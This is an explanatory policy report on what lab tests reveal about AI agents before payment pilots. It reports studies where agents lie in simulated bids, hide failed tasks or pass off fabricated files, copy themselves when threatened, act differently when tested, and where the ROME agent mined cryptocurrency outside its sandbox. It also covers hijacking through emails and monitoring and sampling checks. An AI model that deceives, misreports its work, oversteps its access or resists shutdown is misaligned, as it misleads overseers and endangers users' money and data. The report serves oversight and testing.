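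## What tests of agents show that a pilot may miss

Setting a pass mark for payments requires a reliable record of what each agent did, and the agent itself often writes that record. Laboratory tests suggest that such accounts can be badly wrong. For their September 29 Reuters report, *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, Baptista and Chen (2026) examined more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents built on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or challenged their limits. Most cases came from controlled experiments, many designed to expose failures. Baptista and Chen found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown.

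*AgentDecept* (2026), a set of tests for agents under pressure, distinguishes deception from ordinary error. For example, an agent that imports eight files out of ten and reports that two failed has made an ordinary error, but if it reports that it imported all ten, it has falsified the result. Anyone with the logs can check this without deciding whether software has intentions.

### False claims in a simulated tender

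The first study that Reuters described, *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), tested agents that bid for contracts, a use that the government's May guidance lists. The researchers wrote 50 tenders in fields from technology consulting to retail, and two agents competed for each. Each agent received a private profile of its company's abilities, costs and deadlines, then made an offer to a client that could not see the profile. Another model compared the offers with the profiles and counted the false claims.

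In the basic version, nobody told the agents to deceive, but at least one false claim appeared in 88 percent of sessions with each of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview and Moonshot's Kimi-K2, and in 84 percent with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The rates for the three American models ranged from 86 to 94 percent, so the problem is not limited to Chinese models.

The agents then reviewed a session, rewrote their own instructions and bid again. Reuters reported that deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for the Chinese models, measured as the share of conversational turns with a false claim. The share of sessions with at least one false claim rose by only 4 to 8 points, since it was already high. Over the same step, Qwen's share of contracts won rose from 8 to 44 percent, so a pilot that measured only contracts won would have recorded a great success and missed the rise in deception.

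Asking for honesty had mixed results. When Ying and colleagues steered the agents toward truthful strategies, Kimi and Gemini made false claims in only about 40 percent of turns. But the agents fit more false claims into fewer turns, and the number per session rose above five, compared with about 3.7 after learning without such guidance.

The simulation leaves out some things that discourage lying in business. A real client can ask for references, write penalties into the contract and refuse to hire the same company again. OpenAI's GPT-4o also played both the client and the auditor, though its judgments closely matched those of human reviewers. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would lie in a real tender.

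### Agents that hide a failed task

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, studied a situation closer to office work. They gave agents 200 tasks that could not be completed as requested, for example because a tool was broken or a file did not exist. The instructions were harmless and did not encourage deception.

They count it as deception when the agent's final report scores higher than the record of what happened. Each scores 1 if it makes the job look complete and 0 if it does not.

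They tested 11 models, six of them Chinese. The averages below combine their results for individual models.

| What went wrong and what the agent did | Six Chinese models | Five American models |
|---|---|---|
| It could not open the file but answered without reporting this | 73.8% | 49.0% |
| The file lacked the answer but it gave one anyway | 82.5% | 69.0% |
| It could not open the file and silently used a similar one | 67.5% | 37.0% |
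| It could not download the file and did not report this | 81.7% | 60.5% |

Some agents even invented the missing document. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus passed off a fabricated file as the real one in 35 percent of the tasks without a download tool and in 70 percent of those where the file did not exist. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5 were 5 percent and zero. Guo and colleagues think GPT-5's rates were lower probably because OpenAI had worked specifically on reducing deception. The gap in the table may therefore come from differences in training, which Chinese developers could narrow. GPT-5 also judged the results, which might have favored it, and developers have since released newer models.

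Telling agents not to guess and to report anything unusual reduced hidden failure but did not eliminate it. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the rate fell from 64 to 25 percent for DeepSeek, from 78 to 30 percent for GLM-4.5 and from 83 to 50 percent for Kimi-K2.

Dropping the requirement to answer in a fixed format also helped, cutting DeepSeek's rate from 87.5 to 47.5 percent. This matters for pilots because officials like standard forms. If a payment form has boxes for the payee and the amount but none for "could not read the bill," an agent may fill them with a guess.

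### An agent that acted outside its sandbox

One of the most serious cases arose during training rather than in a safety test. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical paper on the Alibaba-linked agent ROME, reports that a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected an intruder or a faulty setting, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals, and each burst occurred while the agent was using tools and running code.

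The logs showed that the agent had opened a remote connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was part of any task it had been given. The paper does not report how often this behavior occurred. Security systems blocked the activity, and there was no evidence that the agent had established itself outside, according to a summary of the Reuters report by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk.

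The problem did not show up in the charts that tracked ROME's training. A pilot that tracked completed tasks could miss the same behavior, but monitoring network traffic might catch it on the first day. The team later used what it had learned to build training examples of safe behavior, and a good pilot should make similar use of its incidents.

### What Chinese institutes test

The Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for several dangers that a city's adoption figures would not show. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 13 models available by the end of January 2026, eight of them Chinese. The framework covers models that perform badly on purpose during an evaluation, agents that copy themselves when threatened with termination, and agents that pick up unsafe shortcuts from their own memory or tools.

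They found that written safety reminders gave only superficial protection against such shortcuts. Southern Metropolis Daily reported that Wei Tao of Ant Group made a similar point in September, citing research in which about 80 percent of the prohibitions tested could be bypassed. Both findings strengthen the case for spending limits that a bank enforces.

Some of the laboratory's results were reassuring. OpenClaw agents that interacted on Moltbook, a social network for agents, did not clearly become less safe. In hacking exercises, the models failed at long or complex tasks and rarely recovered from their errors, which would have limited the damage they could do then. Newer models may be better at handling such tasks and recovering from errors.

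China Mobile's draft benchmark, by Han and colleagues, scores agents on many of these concerns using pass rates. One measure checks whether any process is still running after an emergency shutdown. In another, an agent modifies itself 100 times and is then checked for disabled safety controls. In a preliminary evaluation, a February version of OpenClaw scored 9.09 out of 100, according to slides for the IETF, the internet standards body that received the draft.

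The scoring still needs work, since the weights on the slides add up to 102 percent. As in Shanghai's draft grades, averaging could also hide a dangerous fault. The draft has 14 measures of how an agent interacts with people and tools, and the slides give that group a weight of 27 percent. An agent that failed one measure completely would lose 27/14, or about 1.9, points out of 100, and that could be the whole penalty for never pausing for a person before making a large transfer.

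The safety benchmark planned by an institute under MIIT focuses less on actions. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that it will cover 31 risks and six areas: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The institute began recruiting companies and experts in July. The benchmark's tests for leaked data and malicious instructions would be useful for agents, but it is designed for generative AI in general.

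CAICT invites companies to register for safety assessments, then issues certificates and publishes results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Registration is voluntary. CAICT has also released a tool for inspecting agents on phones. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that American developers do considerably more voluntary safety testing than Chinese ones, though Alibaba, Z.ai and Xiaomi have begun setting up internal evaluation teams, according to Newtalk's summary.

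### Which failures an ordinary pilot would reveal

Pilots are good at finding common errors. If an agent gets one payment in 50 wrong, 300 payments will produce about six mistakes, and the chance of seeing none is only about 0.2 percent. Pilots should also reveal excess permissions early if anyone checks, since an administrator can list the accounts an agent can reach and notice that a bill-paying agent has access to the payroll. Rare failures are much harder to find, as the earlier calculation for trials without incidents showed.

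Officials who rely on an agent's own reports can miss even common failures. Suppose an agent fails to complete 500 of 10,000 payments and hides 62.5 percent of those failures, the average for all 11 models when Guo and colleagues broke the file-reading tool. Officials would count about 188 failures and report a failure rate of 1.9 percent instead of 5 percent. The hidden share for real payments could be much lower, but officials could not determine it from the agent's reports.

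A small independent check would probably expose the problem. The agent in this example reports about 9,812 successful payments, and about 312 of them are false. If inspectors chose 100 of these reports at random and compared them with the electricity company's records, they would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false report.

Resistance to attacks has to be tested deliberately, because an agent's handling of genuine bills shows little about how it would handle forged ones. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, tried to hijack an agent running on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 through emails, calendar events and documents, using the most effective of 31 public attacks. Z.ai had not reported any results of its own on agent security benchmarks.

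An agent's behavior can also change with the circumstances of the trial. In *DecepEval* (2026), agents deceived more often in all three types of task when the situation rewarded deception. An agent might report honestly in a pilot where nothing depends on its success, then report falsely when a bonus or contract depends on it. The difference would be larger if the model recognized the test and altered its behavior, a concern listed in Framework 3.0. Organizers could look for such differences by comparing announced tests with logs from ordinary working days, but a model that behaved the same way in both might still act differently once the pilot ended.

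A trial of one agent also cannot show what happens when many agents share information. Suppose a company's purchasing agent saves a criminal's account number in a shared database, and 50 other agents use it to pay suppliers, though each could have passed its own test. Han and colleagues propose testing for this by planting a false conclusion in a shared knowledge base and checking whether other agents act on it. Specialists at the September conference also wanted supervisors to examine how agents delegate tasks and pass data to one another. Few city pilots will bring together enough companies' agents to examine these interactions.

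### The case for simulated trials

Huang Dianzhong, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, thinks agents should make their dangerous mistakes in a simulation first. He said in September that human demonstrations include few abnormal situations, and that a working business cannot let an agent fail repeatedly under dangerous conditions. He proposed combining realistic virtual workplaces with standard safety tests, according to National Business Daily. Agents would practice and correct their errors in these workplaces, while testers measured how they handled permissions, tasks and emergencies.

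A simulated bank could send an agent thousands of forged invoices without risking anyone's money. It could also repeat the same network failure after every software update, whereas such a failure might not occur in a city pilot for years. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs without a failure, which would be much easier to complete in simulation than in a district of small shops.

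But a simulation contains only the conditions its builders thought of. ROME acted outside the sandbox its developers had designed, in ways they had not expected. Builders who modeled one robotaxi losing its connection might not have modeled a hundred stopping across Wuhan on the same evening. Han and colleagues exclude live data from outside networks that testers cannot reproduce. This makes results comparable but removes some of the unpredictability that agents face at work.

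Simulations would improve if they included real incidents from companies. Huang's plan depends on industries turning their procedures and faults into training scenarios, but companies may not want competitors to learn about their faults. He also proposed a national demonstration base in Chengdu, where he went to university.

### How agents differ from cars, loans and data

Agents share some features with each of the three earlier fields, so no single record predicts how pilots for agents will turn out.

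| | Automated cars | Online loans | Traded data | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed place of use | Approved roads during trials | None | An exchange, but most trade bypasses it | Only if an organization isolates them |
| Licensed operator | Yes for robotaxis | No during most of the boom | Often not | Banks yes, most others no |
| Visible harm | Usually | Only once money ran out | Rarely | Varies with the task |
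| Frequency of updates | Regular | Terms mostly fixed once signed | A sold file stays the same | Can change after any task |
| Ease of copying | Low | Fairly high | Very high | Very high |

Lessons from the driving pilots about where a system is used apply to agents only when an organization confines its agent. A bank that keeps a loan agent on its own servers controls where the agent can go, much as a test road limits where a car can go. An agent on a resident's laptop is closer to the lending platforms that took money nationwide.

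The central bank's sandbox is a good guide to licensing agents run by banks, but not a free program like OpenClaw, where one person writes the software, a company supplies the model and the user installs it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes responsibility for agents as spread among developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source communities. Chen Liang, a law dean in Chongqing, argued at the September conference that liability should fall on whoever controlled the system's goals and risk limits, could have prevented the harm, or profited from it. That would let courts assign blame after an accident, but a regulator would still have no single operator to license beforehand.

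Whether the records on visible harm apply to agents depends on what the agent does. If an agent drives a delivery robot into a shop window, witnesses will report it, as they would a car crash. If it leaks data, the harm is harder to see, as with a bad sale of personal data, and the lending and data records are the more relevant warning. In September, Z.ai disabled some functions of its coding assistant after users reported that it had secretly uploaded their complete code to a server abroad, according to Newtalk. Those users had the skills to notice, but most people who use an agent to pay bills do not.

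Regulators' experience in earlier fields doesn't fully prepare them for how often agents change. The closest model is Shenzhen's rule that carmakers must file updates affecting automated driving, and regulators could require something similar for agents. But an agent can also change without a new software version, by saving memories, adding skills or rewriting its instructions. The bidding agents, for example, made more false claims after reviewing a single session. A certificate would therefore have to cover an agent's memory and tools as well as its version number, or require new tests after the agent has been in use for a while.

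Agents differ from cars most in how easily they can be copied. Every additional robotaxi costs money and needs a number plate, which gives officials time to react. An agent can spread as quickly as people can download it, and Stan (2026) reports in *Chinese-powered AI agents show the same deception as their US rivals* that agents built on Chinese models have copied themselves in tests. The data record applies best here, because a city could not recall installed copies of an unsafe agent, just as a seller cannot recall a customer list that the buyer has already passed on.
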